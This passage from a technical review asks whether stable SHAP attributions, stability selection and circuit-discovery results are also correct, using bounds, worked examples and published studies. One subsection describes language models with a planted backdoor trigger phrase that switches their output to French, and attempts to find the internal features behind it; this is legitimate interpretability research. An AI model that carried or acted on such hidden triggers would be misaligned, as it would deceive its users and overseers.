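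The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight, so Kernel SHAP starts with those. For a model with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, it includes all 30 coalitions in which one feature is known or one is missing, then all 210 in which two are known or two are missing. It draws the other 960 at random from the rest, so different runs fit the regression to different coalitions.

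The proposed alternative, ST-SHAP, fills each layer completely before moving to the next. In this example, it would include all 910 coalitions with three features known or three missing, leaving 50 to draw at random. If the budget runs out exactly at the end of a layer, nothing is drawn at random and repeated runs agree perfectly. For one case in a bean dataset, 20 runs of ordinary Kernel SHAP had an agreement of 0.74 on the four most important features. That figure is probably an average, because the paper's formula can't produce a value between 0.6 and 1 for lists of four.

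Kelodjou and colleagues also tested a fast version that uses only the first layer. It is completely stable, and on a dataset of Boston house prices its scores were almost identical to exact SHAP values. But for a random forest that predicted credit card defaults, the average R² between the two sets of scores was only 0.02 over ten cases. Giving every feature the same score would produce an R² of zero. The rankings were closer, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. An auditor who only compared reruns would have missed these differences, because the reruns agreed perfectly.

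Besides coalition sampling, the training seed and the choice of background rows also add noise. Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of changing the seed and of redrawing 100 background rows for a fixed model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing did on their two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while redrawing changed them more on the two larger ones, with about 45,000 rows each. For a neural network trained on one of the larger datasets, which concerned consumer credit, the leading feature differed between two runs on the same applicant 43% of the time. That model had ten features, so the budget of 1,024 coalitions was enough to cover every possible one, and the background rows are the likely cause.

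One remedy is to replace the random background rows with a few cluster averages from K-means. This greatly reduced the variation between runs but moved the explanations away from those based on all the training rows. For a decision tree on the same credit data, 89% of the K-means explanations differed from the full-background ones in their top three features by more than a randomised reference level, compared with 6% of the explanations that used random background rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that the K-means version targets a slightly different quantity, so the difference is not simply an error. The auditor still has to decide which quantity to report, and agreement between runs doesn't help with that.

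### Attribution separability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how many of the top ranks stay the same under this kind of rerun. They run an explainer 50 times on the same case, estimate the distribution of each feature's score and calculate how much the distributions overlap. The separation between two features is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose pairwise separations all reach a chosen threshold (0.9 in the main experiments).

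If two scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and their averages differ by Δ, the separation is

(2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ).

Reaching 0.9 requires Δ to be at least 2.67σ. If a score varies by half a percentage point from run to run, two features' scores must differ by about 1.3 points to count as separated. An auditor cannot improve the result just by rerunning the explainer, because that gives a more precise estimate of σ but doesn't reduce it. Using more draws within each run does reduce σ.

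One study compared SHAP, LIME and two other explainers, one of them purely random, on 50 cases from each of four datasets. For random forests, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME in every case on the customer churn and diabetes datasets, in 96% of cases on the mobile phone dataset and in 74% on the heart disease dataset. On the churn and diabetes datasets, SHAP reached the maximum separation of 1 for every pair of neighbouring ranks because it used so many samples that its scores barely changed.

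Conti and colleagues state that k-stability doesn't test faithfulness. They note that a completely unfaithful method can achieve perfect k-stability if its scores settle on arbitrary but distinct values. A faithful method can also score badly when two features are almost equally important.

### What an audit report should state

An auditor who reports selection frequencies should state what changed between runs and what stayed fixed. Readers need to know how many rows there were, who chose them, what period or group they came from, and whether the developer had trained on any of them. An auditor who retrained the model should also state whether the data, random seed or settings varied, and how the deployed model's explanation compares with those of the retrained models.

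The auditor should also report the explainer's settings, including the number of coalitions and the source of the background rows. Before splitting the sample, the auditor should rerun the explainer on all of it, with more draws each time, until the list of top features stops changing. Otherwise, computational noise lowers the selection frequencies and looks like sampling error. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of explanations over repeated runs instead of the explanation from a single run. For a fixed model, the most useful addition is the gap between the last feature on the list and the first one left off, with its standard error.

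A lender's auditor might write: "We drew 4,000 applications at random from all those received in June 2026. The developer had not used any of them for training. We kept the deployed model fixed and computed SHAP scores on 100 random halves of this sample, using the same 500 background rows each time. The same five features ranked highest in 95 of the 100 halves. In the full sample, the fifth feature's average score was 0.4 points higher than the sixth's, with a standard error of 0.2."

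## Whether unimportant features behave as the bounds assume

With independent halves, an auditor can use Shah and Samworth's theorem to limit how many features with a low selection probability get onto the list. But most readers of an audit will want a limit on false selections, which requires unimportant features to have low selection probabilities. Under Meinshausen and Bühlmann's two conditions, every unimportant feature has a selection probability of at most q/p, the average over all features. Integrated path stability selection (IPSS) relies on a similar cap on the probability that an unimportant feature is selected on both halves of a pair.

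### A bound that fails

Suppose an audit covers 100 features, and the base procedure selects them with these probabilities on each half of the data.

| Features | Number | Selection probability | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unimportant but favoured | 5 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| Other unimportant | 90 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Then q = 10.8, and at a threshold of 0.9 the original upper bound on the expected number of false selections is 10.8²/(0.8 × 100), or about 1.46.

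The true expected number is at least 4. On average, the base procedure omits each favoured feature on 2% of the halves. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it omits a given one on more than 10% of the halves is at most 0.02/0.1, or 20%. Each of the five therefore reaches the threshold with probability at least 80%, and 5 × 0.8 = 4.

The base procedure here is far better than random guessing, since nearly half of the features it selects are important, compared with 5% of all features. It selects the average unimportant feature on only about 6% of halves. The bound fails because five unimportant features account for most of those selections, and a feature's chance of being kept depends on the square of its selection probability. If the same selections were spread evenly across all 95 unimportant features, the limit would be 0.44.

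IPSS is further off because it assumes more. With B = 100 and a single cutoff, its formula gives about 0.0013 expected false selections for the same list, roughly 3,000 times too few. Shah and Samworth's theorem still holds and limits the average number of features kept from the group of 90 to 0.12, but this limit excludes the five favoured features.

### How attributions favour some unimportant features

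Conditional SHAP could produce the pattern in the table if each important feature had a close proxy that the model ignores. As in the earlier three-feature example, each proxy would receive part of the important feature's score, while unrelated features would score about zero. Interventional SHAP avoids this for a fixed model. But if the auditor retrains, the new models may use the proxies, and selecting the proxies would then be a false selection if importance means adding information about the outcome.

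Top-k selection adds a different problem, because it fills k places whether or not k features matter. Suppose a model uses two of its 20 features and the auditor selects the top five. Exact interventional SHAP gives the 18 unused features a score of zero, so three of them fill the remaining places on a tie. If the software breaks ties by column order, it selects the same three on every half, and they end up on the final list. The original bound at a threshold of 0.9 is 1.56 false selections, but the true number is three.

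The bound can still hold when unused features fill the remaining places. If the software broke ties at random, each unused feature would have a selection probability of 3/18, or about 17%, and the expected number of false selections would be at most 0.63. An auditor can also choose not to select features with a score of zero.

That doesn't help when a model has learned accidental patterns. Suppose none of the 20 features is related to default, but the model gives each a small weight. On a large enough audit sample, the same five features will rank highest on nearly every half. Those five selections are correct if "important" means that the model uses the feature, but false if it means that the feature predicts default.

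Unimportant features can also behave differently because they contain different types of data. In a dataset of n rows, a decision tree can split a continuous feature such as income at n − 1 points, but it can split a yes-or-no feature in only one way. The continuous feature has many more chances to produce a split that looks useful by accident. In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) prove that when the outcome is independent of each feature, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature approaches 1 as the number of rows grows. If the outcome is independent of all the features taken together, and the trees are shallow and never split small groups of rows, the continuous features eventually get all of the importance. Neither result requires correlation between features.

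They also ran simulations with 200 rows and 50 features, half continuous and half binary, in which five of each type mattered. Random forests regularly ranked all 25 continuous features above all the binary ones. These rankings came from the same kind of training scores that Melikechi and colleagues use with IPSS. SHAP scores work differently, but they would probably share some of the bias in retrained models, since a model that splits on a noise feature depends on it.

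Li and Melikechi remedy this by adding a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every categorical value, which makes all the values distinct and gives every feature the same number of possible splits. In the easiest of their four settings, this raised the probability that a randomly chosen important feature outscored a randomly chosen unimportant one from 0.80 to 0.94. It hardly changed the rankings from XGBoost, a version of gradient boosting, but it improved selection when they combined XGBoost with IPSS.

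### Planting features that cannot matter

Auditors usually don't know which real features are unimportant, so they can't check the condition directly. But they can add artificial features that they know to be unimportant, run the whole procedure, and count how many of these reach the threshold. If several do when the bound is below one, something is wrong.

Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, use planted features to set the threshold itself. Their method, Stabl, is meant for medical datasets with thousands of measurements per patient. It works as follows:

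1. Create one artificial feature for each real one, either by shuffling the real feature's values across rows or by making a knockoff.
2. Refit the lasso, or a similar method, on random halves of the data with the real and artificial features together.
3. For each possible threshold, divide 1 + the number of artificial features that reach it by the number of real features that do.
4. Use the threshold with the lowest ratio, and keep the real features that reach it.

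The ratio estimates the share of false selections. Suppose 12 real and 3 artificial features reach a threshold of 0.6, so the ratio is (3 + 1)/12, or 33%. At 0.8, 9 real features and no artificial ones pass, which gives (0 + 1)/9, or 11%. At 0.95, only 4 real features are left and the ratio rises to 25%. Stabl would choose 0.8 because it gives the lowest ratio.

In simulations, the estimate was conservative, consistently exceeding the actual false discovery rate. On a dataset of 37,184 RNA measurements from pregnant women, Stabl with the lasso kept nine features and predicted pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder, about as well as an ordinary lasso with more than 20 times as many. In another pregnancy study, Stabl set thresholds of 71% for proteins, 37% for metabolites and 48% for immune-cell measurements. The original bound requires a threshold above 50%, so it doesn't apply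 to the last two.

Stabl's own guarantee is that the true share of false selections has at most a 1/(1 + Δ) chance of being at least 1 + Δ times the estimate. The true share could therefore be at least double the estimate up to half the time, although Hédou and colleagues prove a tighter result for cases with many false selections. The guarantee is weak for short lists. If an auditor keeps five features, the estimate is at least 1/5, so there could be up to a 50% chance that at least 40% of the list is false.

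The guarantee also has its own exchangeability condition, which requires that swapping any of the artificial and unimportant features with one another leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Shuffled features can't meet this condition when some unimportant features are correlated with important ones, because shuffling removes the correlation. In the example with 100 features, shuffled copies of the five favoured features would presumably behave like the other 90. At a threshold of 0.9, the estimate would then be about 1/10, although nearly half of the list would be false. Huang and colleagues' check, which scrambles the outcomes instead, doesn't detect the problem for a similar reason, since scrambling leaves no important features for the unimportant ones to inherit credit from.

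Knockoffs are better suited to this, because the knockoff of a proxy has the same correlation with the important feature as the proxy itself, so it can be selected for the same bad reason and show up in the count. Full exchangeability still fails, since a proxy can't be swapped with a feature that is unrelated to everything. Hédou and colleagues say that Stabl's validity depends on how good the artificial features are, and plan to study a weaker condition that requires each feature to be interchangeable only with its own copy.

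### Planting features in a fixed model

Planting artificial features works in Stabl because the lasso is refitted with them and can select them. A deployed model has no inputs for them. If an auditor adds an artificial column to the audit sample, the model doesn't use it, so its interventional SHAP value is always zero and provides no information about the other features.

Shuffling an existing column doesn't create an unimportant feature either, because the model still uses the column even though its values no longer belong to the right applicants. In a linear model, shuffling only moves the column's interventional SHAP scores to different rows, so their average absolute value over the full sample doesn't change.

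Conditional SHAP is an exception, because it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model doesn't use. An auditor could add knockoffs of the model's inputs, compute conditional scores for all the features together, and count how many knockoffs rank in the top five. Each of these would be a false selection if importance means use by the model. Adding knockoffs also shifts some of the attribution away from the real features, so the scores differ slightly from those in the original audit.

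Another option is to train a substitute model that imitates the deployed model's outputs, with artificial features among its inputs. The deployed model can't have used these features, so any credit they get is a mistake, but the mistake may come from the substitute. A developer could instead include a few columns of random numbers when training the model it will deploy. If the attributions later rank one of these columns highly, the auditor knows features of no predictive value can get onto the list, although the model may well be using the column.

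### Adding noise to the inputs

*2D Stability Selection* tries to remove correlated irrelevant features rather than detect them. Resampling rows leaves the correlation between two features intact, so the method also changes the feature values:

1. Put the features on a common scale and choose several noise levels, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 standard deviations.
2. At each level, draw random halves of the data and add fresh, independent noise of that size to every feature value.
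3. Run the base procedure on each noisy half and compute the selection frequencies at each level.
4. Average each feature's frequencies over the levels, and keep the features whose average reaches the threshold.

If the base procedure selects a feature on 98% of halves without noise but on only 10% at each of the other four noise levels, the feature's average selection rate is 28%, far below a threshold of 0.9.

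With the lasso, adding noise of standard deviation δ to the features raises the average squared error by δ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. This increase is a ridge penalty, which turns the lasso into the elastic net. The penalty can help because the lasso alone can select an irrelevant feature however many rows there are. If the important features are uncorrelated with one another, this can happen when the irrelevant feature's correlations with them add up to more than 1 or less than −1, after reversing the sign of each correlation where the important feature's coefficient is negative.

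In one of the paper's examples, the five correlations are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and the coefficients are −4, −2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The correlations add up to 1.125 when each takes the sign of its coefficient, so the lasso can wrongly keep the irrelevant feature. But that feature is almost unrelated to the outcome, because the two large negative effects nearly cancel the three small positive ones. The ridge penalty makes the sizes of the coefficients matter as well as their signs. With noise of 0.5 and a lasso penalty of 0.05, the sum falls from 1.125 to 0.5, and the lasso should drop the feature.

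For an ordinary proxy, which has no such cancellation, the same formula gives the opposite result. Suppose that x₁ has a coefficient of 1, the irrelevant x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and the penalty is 0.1. Without noise, the figure is 0.8, so the lasso leaves x₂ out when there is enough data. With noise of 0.5, the figure rises to 2.24 and the lasso selects x₂, because once x₁ is noisy, x₂ is useful as a second measurement of the same thing. The paper warns that noise can make selection worse, and this may be the more common case for auditors worried about proxies.

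The error theorem uses the earlier bound for a fixed set of features, Σp_k² / (2τ − 1), but replaces each p_k² with its average over the noise levels. It requires separate noise for each half. The selection probabilities are normally unknown, but if the base procedure always selects q features and the irrelevant features are exchangeable at every noise level, the bound becomes q² / ((2τ − 1)m), where m is the number of irrelevant features. Correlated irrelevant features violate the exchangeability assumption, as they do in the original theorem.

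The paper tested this formula in 240 settings with 1,000 features. Five features were relevant, and one or five others were correlated with them. Ordinary stability selection exceeded the limit on false selections in 21 settings. In one, a single correlated feature had a selection probability of 0.61. Each test used one pair of halves, so the chance of selecting that feature on both was 0.61², or 0.37, which alone exceeded the limit of 0.126 for all false selections together. With noise, the number of false selections never exceeded 40% of the limit.

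A further comparison suggests that the random noise is unnecessary. It included an elastic net with one fixed ridge penalty, run on ordinary halves. These are the results for 400 rows:

| Correlated irrelevant features | Method | Selected at least one of them | Found exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Stability selection with the lasso | 73% | 26.5% |
| One | The same with noise | 5% | 68% |
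| One | Stability selection with the elastic net | 2% | 79.5% |
| Five | Stability selection with the lasso | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Five | The same with noise | 0% | 8.5% |
| Five | Stability selection with the elastic net | 2.5% | 78% |

The paper concludes that the ridge penalty causes the effect. With 200 rows and one correlated feature, noise also reduced the share of runs that found exactly the right set of features, from 21% to 4.5%. All of these runs set the threshold at the largest gap between the sorted frequencies, a choice the theorem doesn't cover.

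Meinshausen and Bühlmann used random penalties on the riboflavin data. In their simulation with two relevant features and an irrelevant third, random penalties also made the relevant features easier to separate from the irrelevant one.

### Noise and attributions

The theorem in *2D Stability Selection* allows any base procedure, so in principle an auditor could train a model on each noisy half, compute SHAP scores and select the top five. But the reason to expect an improvement comes from penalised linear models, and the paper doesn't test attributions. A model trained on noisy inputs may well rely more on proxies, as the lasso does in the example with x₂.

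If the model is fixed, the auditor can add noise only to the audit sample. For a linear model with standardised, normally distributed features, this increases every average interventional SHAP score by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change.

Noise does affect conditional SHAP, because it weakens the correlations. In the earlier example, where the model is x₁ + 0.3x₃, the unused feature x₂ had a score of 0.4x₂ and ranked above x₃. Noise of standard deviation δ lowers the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from 0.8 to 0.8/(1 + δ²), and the multiplier on x₂ is half of that. It is 0.32 at δ = 0.5, still above the 0.3 on x₃, but 0.26 at δ = 0.75 and 0.20 at δ = 1. Over the five noise levels, with large halves, x₂ would be in the top two about 60% of the time and x₃ about 40%, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep only x₁. The noise removes the false selection of x₂ but doesn't recover x₃, whereas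 switching to interventional SHAP would recover it.

### An experiment with known answers

None of these simulations used SHAP. To test whether the bounds hold for SHAP, researchers would need cases where they know which features are unimportant and where some of those features are close proxies for the important ones.

To test the bounds for a fixed model, researchers could train a boosted model on only some columns of a large real dataset, so that the correlations are realistic and the columns left out are unused by construction. They would then draw 1,000 fresh audit samples, run complementary pairs on each, and check whether the average number of unused features kept exceeds the bound. They should vary the strength of the proxies, the number of features, and whether k is larger than the number of features the model uses. Exact interventional SHAP with a cutoff above zero is certain to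 pass, since unused features score zero. Conditional SHAP will fail if the proxies are strong enough, and the experiment would show whether proxies in real data are that strong.

For retrained models the answer is harder to predict. Li and Melikechi's simulations would be a good starting point, because they include a version in which each continuous feature has a correlation of 0.71 with a binary partner. Researchers could replace the training scores with SHAP scores and count a selection as false if the feature is not in the formula that generated the outcome. They would need more than the 100 trials per setting in the original simulations. If false selections are rare and roughly independent, an average of 0.05 false selections per trial has a standard error of about 0.022 over 100 trials and 0.007 over 1,000. They should also count the important features each method finds, because a method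 that selects no features satisfies every bound.

Planting shuffled features and knockoffs in the same runs would be worthwhile. If the number of planted features that were selected closely tracked the number of original features selected by mistake, auditors could use planting on datasets where nobody knows which features are unimportant.

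## Whether stable explanations are more often correct

Researchers have run many experiments in which they know, or can measure, what a model relies on. Most compare explanation methods and do not cover error bounds. But in some, researchers also measured how much the explanations vary between runs, which gives evidence on whether stable explanations tend to be correct.

### Early tests on image classifiers

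An image classifier's features are pixels, so its attributions for a picture form another picture, called a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. Gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative values in the gradient calculation, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model.

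Guided backpropagation involves no randomness, so an auditor who only reran it on the same picture would get the same result every time and miss the problem.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) revised this result and reports that the outcome of the test depends on the pictures. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a correct map and an edge map may both outline the bird, which would make the original test hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the layer-by-layer version of the test.

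Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured correctness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels in every picture with an average colour, retraining the network from scratch and checking how far its accuracy fell. If a method finds the pixels that matter, replacing them should reduce accuracy more than replacing random pixels. Retraining is necessary because networks do badly on pictures unlike any they have seen. When a random 90% of pixels were replaced, accuracy on the ImageNet dataset dropped from 77% to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained network reached 64%.

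On three datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 maps from noisy copies of the same picture, was no better than random, and for two of the three methods it was worse than a single map. But squaring each of the 15 maps before averaging, or taking their variance, did far better than random. All three versions used the same number of runs, so the improvement came from how they combined the maps.

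This measure of correctness tests a retrained network instead of the one that the maps explain, and the retrained network can make up for a missing pixel by using its neighbours. The measure may also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved one method's result just by smoothing its maps, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry ones. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful versions tended to remove whole objects instead of scattered pixels, so this bias could account for part of those versions' lead.

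### Signals planted in the training data

A more direct approach is to train a model to rely on something known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to classify bone age. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays switched the prediction to the pre-puberty class more than 85% of the time. Their comparison models were ones on which none of the planted signals had this effect more than 10% of the time. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

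The table shows how closely each method's maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and unrelated pictures score close to 0.

| Task | Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
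| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All three methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, gradient maps highlighted it slightly more when the model did not rely on it, with standard errors of only about 0.01. An auditor who reran the method on more photographs would keep seeing the tag highlighted with either model.

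The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. Without a warning about planted signals, participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. They clearly rejected it only when they had a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's dependence on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for all types of explainer and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal signals the user does not suspect.

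### Stability, accuracy and the right features

The largest study of stability uses tabular data. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) randomly split each dataset into training and test rows 100 times, retrained the models after each split and compared the top-ranked features. Most rankings were unstable. On one DNA dataset, the average overlap between runs (where 1 means identical rankings) was above 0.9 for permutation importance with random forests and below 0.3 for every other method.

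For most datasets, the fitted line relating a model's accuracy to the stability of its rankings was flat, and only two datasets had a significant slope. One was the riboflavin data, where neural networks had almost no accuracy or stability. No method had significantly more stable rankings on the datasets it predicted better. Each line was fitted to a small number of methods or datasets, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

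Predictive accuracy is also a poor measure of whether an explanation is correct, because a model can predict well while an attribution method misdescribes it. Gan and colleagues define a reliable interpretation as one that is close to the truth, but they did not measure this for feature rankings. Neither did Caraker and colleagues, whose survey of 77 datasets counted only changes in rank. The clustering part of Gan and colleagues' study comes closer, because the true groups are known. On a breast cancer dataset, the groupings were moderately stable from run to run, but their agreement with the true groups was zero.

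Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, measured stability and correctness separately. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each of several artificial datasets with known relevant features, and selected as many features as were relevant. They tested two global versions of the Shapley value. Shapley effects divide the variation in a model's output among the features, while SAGE divides the model's predictive performance among them. They compared these with SHAP and two standard feature-selection methods for logistic regression, a greedy search that builds the set in steps and an optimal search that considers whole sets.

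Each type of model had a harder dataset, with fewer cases of the rarer outcome per feature, and an easier one, with more. The table gives the stability of the selected sets, on the scale where a stability above 0.75 counts as excellent.

| Model | Selection method | Harder dataset | Easier dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Greedy search | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | Optimal search | 0.77 | 0.94 |
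| Logistic regression | Shapley effects | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | SAGE | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | Shapley effects | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | SAGE | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On the harder datasets, stability was a poor indicator of correctness. The greedy search was the most stable method for logistic regression, but no method consistently found the right set of features for that model. With XGBoost, all three methods had stability scores just below excellent but almost never found the right set. Stability was much more informative on the easier datasets, where the optimal search was both the most stable method and the most often right. With XGBoost on these datasets, SAGE and Shapley effects usually found the right set, while the less stable SHAP rarely did.

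A set with five of the six relevant features still counts as wrong here, and many of the stable but wrong sets were probably close to right. The datasets also differed in more than the amount of data. The easier dataset for logistic regression had 14 features instead of 53, so the gain in stability does not come only from having more cases per feature.

### Planted triggers in language models

Researchers can test an explanation of a language model more directly, by switching off components inside the model and seeing what changes. The features in these studies usually come from a sparse autoencoder rather than from the model's inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

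In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless planted trigger. When an English prompt ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. The researchers scored each autoencoder feature by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the model's preference for French over English words. In the last layer of the larger model, three features associated with the trigger were among the 20 highest-scoring features on 92%, 92% and 68% of 50 prompts. Switching off all three did not reduce the share of French continuations, which went from 71% to 77%.

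Two of these features would pass a threshold of 0.9. The autoencoders in this series have 131,072 features, so with 20 selected each time, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula limits the expected number of false selections to 20²/(0.8 × 131,072), or about 0.004. If a false selection is a feature that does not control the switch to French, both features that pass are false selections.

That definition may be too strict. The scores describe the model's next-word prediction, and the three features may well reflect earlier layers' selection of French. The selection rule was also lenient. The researchers trained the autoencoders to keep very few features active, and an inactive feature scores zero, so being active may have been nearly enough to reach the top 20. Across both models, 105 of 130 candidate features were in the top 20 on at least half of the prompts.

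A comparison within layer 15 avoids the second problem because it does not use attributions. One feature of the attention output was active on nearly every triggered prompt and almost never on other text, but switching off the leading attention features did not reduce French continuations. The best feature in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, identified triggered prompts almost as reliably. Switching off the leading features there cut French continuations from 82% to 3%. An auditor could not have determined from recurrence alone which of these features to remove.

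Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, looked at agreement between methods instead of between runs. They trained a small neural network to classify the sentiment of film reviews from autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. For 116 features, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing each feature inside GPT-2. Their correlations with the direction of the effect were slightly negative and not significant.

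The setup may explain part of this gap, because the attributions explain the small network while the interventions measure GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". A test with known edits gave a more mixed result. When the researchers added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activity had changed outranked one chosen for comparison 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

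Averaging also had mixed effects. Among active features, SHAP scores averaged over many sentences ranked the size of the effects better than scores for the single sentence did (correlations of 0.37 and 0.08), but they did worse on direction (−0.44 and 0.09). Averaged scores should vary less from sample to sample, although the study did not test this. If they do, the more stable explanation was better for ranking size but worse for direction.

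### Resampling circuits

A circuit is a small set of a network's internal connections that supposedly accounts for one behaviour. To find one, researchers usually score every connection, average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest, which is close to top-k selection. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran this process under three kinds of change to the data, including 100 bootstrap samples. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. They measured correctness by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole model's.

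| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset of the same general kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Higher overlap goes with lower error here, which is some of the best evidence that stability and correctness are related. But there are only three rows, and they don't cover the same tasks. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for choosing a singular or plural verb, a task on which circuit error was high (0.73 to 0.76) in the model for which they give details. Leaving out a hard task would lower the last figure whether or not stability mattered.

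The comparison of settings is evidence against a link between stability and correctness. In one model, two versions of the method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task about comparing years. The circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet their errors were 0.20 and 0.19. On a task about identifying a person in a sentence, two versions found the same six connections, but the errors were 0.69 and 0.82, probably because the versions fill in the rest of the network differently.

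Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They do not propose this threshold as a test of correctness, and their data would not support that use.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a way of scoring connections that gives more stable circuits. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method and were about as faithful. The gain in stability therefore came without a matching gain in correctness.

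They also found a case in which instability was informative. When GPT-2 Small chose between singular and plural verbs, its circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the wording of the prompt. A researcher who found different circuits after rephrasing a prompt might conclude that the method was unreliable, when the model was in fact using different connections. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would give a more stable circuit, but it would not describe either group very well.

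Measures of faithfulness are noisy too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) computed the faithfulness score of the same circuit on resampled test data. For one task, the score varied by about 122 percentage points because it is divided by a difference that was close to zero. A study that compares stability with a measure this noisy could easily miss a real relationship.

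### Correct by which measure?

Even without noise, two reasonable measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses several such measures, including sufficiency, which measures how much the output changes when the model is given only the selected features, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much it changes when the model is given only the other features.

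Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points of risk if the applicant has a missed payment, a past default or both, and 3 points for high debt. An applicant with all three problems gets 13 points. The missed payment is a better explanation than the debt by sufficiency, because the model would give 10 points with only the missed payment visible and 3 with only the debt visible. The debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the total by 3, while removing the missed payment changes nothing as long as the past default still adds the 10 points. A method that selected the missed payment on every run would be stable, but its choice would be correct only by sufficiency.

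### Within one method and between methods

Within one method, more repeatable explanations seem more likely to be correct when noise is the main source of error. SAGE and Shapley effects became more stable and more often right on the easier datasets, and fewer accidental patterns in the data would improve both. The relationship disappears once the remaining errors are systematic, as with the hospital tag or the earlier example in which conditional SHAP always favored an unused feature. It can even reverse when features are collinear, because averaging scores over retrained models makes a ranking more stable but moves it away from the scores of any single model, as Caraker and colleagues show.

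The evidence that stable explanations are more often correct is much weaker when comparing different methods. The greedy search was the most stable method on a dataset where it often missed the right set, and the new circuit method was more stable than the standard one but no more faithful. The easier datasets in Wallsberger and colleagues' study are the main exception. Ranking methods by stability is unlikely to give the same order as ranking them by correctness, because each method has its own systematic errors.

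Instability is usually stronger evidence against an explanation than stability is for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all explanations are correct and that a correct one passes a stability check 95% of the time. If the wrong explanations all come from noise and pass 20% of the time, passing raises the chance that an explanation is correct from 50% to about 83%, and failing lowers it to about 6%. If they all come from a systematic error and pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 50% whether the explanation passes or fails.

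| Source of the wrong explanations | Chance of being correct after passing | Chance of being correct after failing |
|---|---|---|
| All noise | 83% | 6% |
| Half noise, half systematic error | 62% | 11% |
| All systematic error | 50% | 50% |

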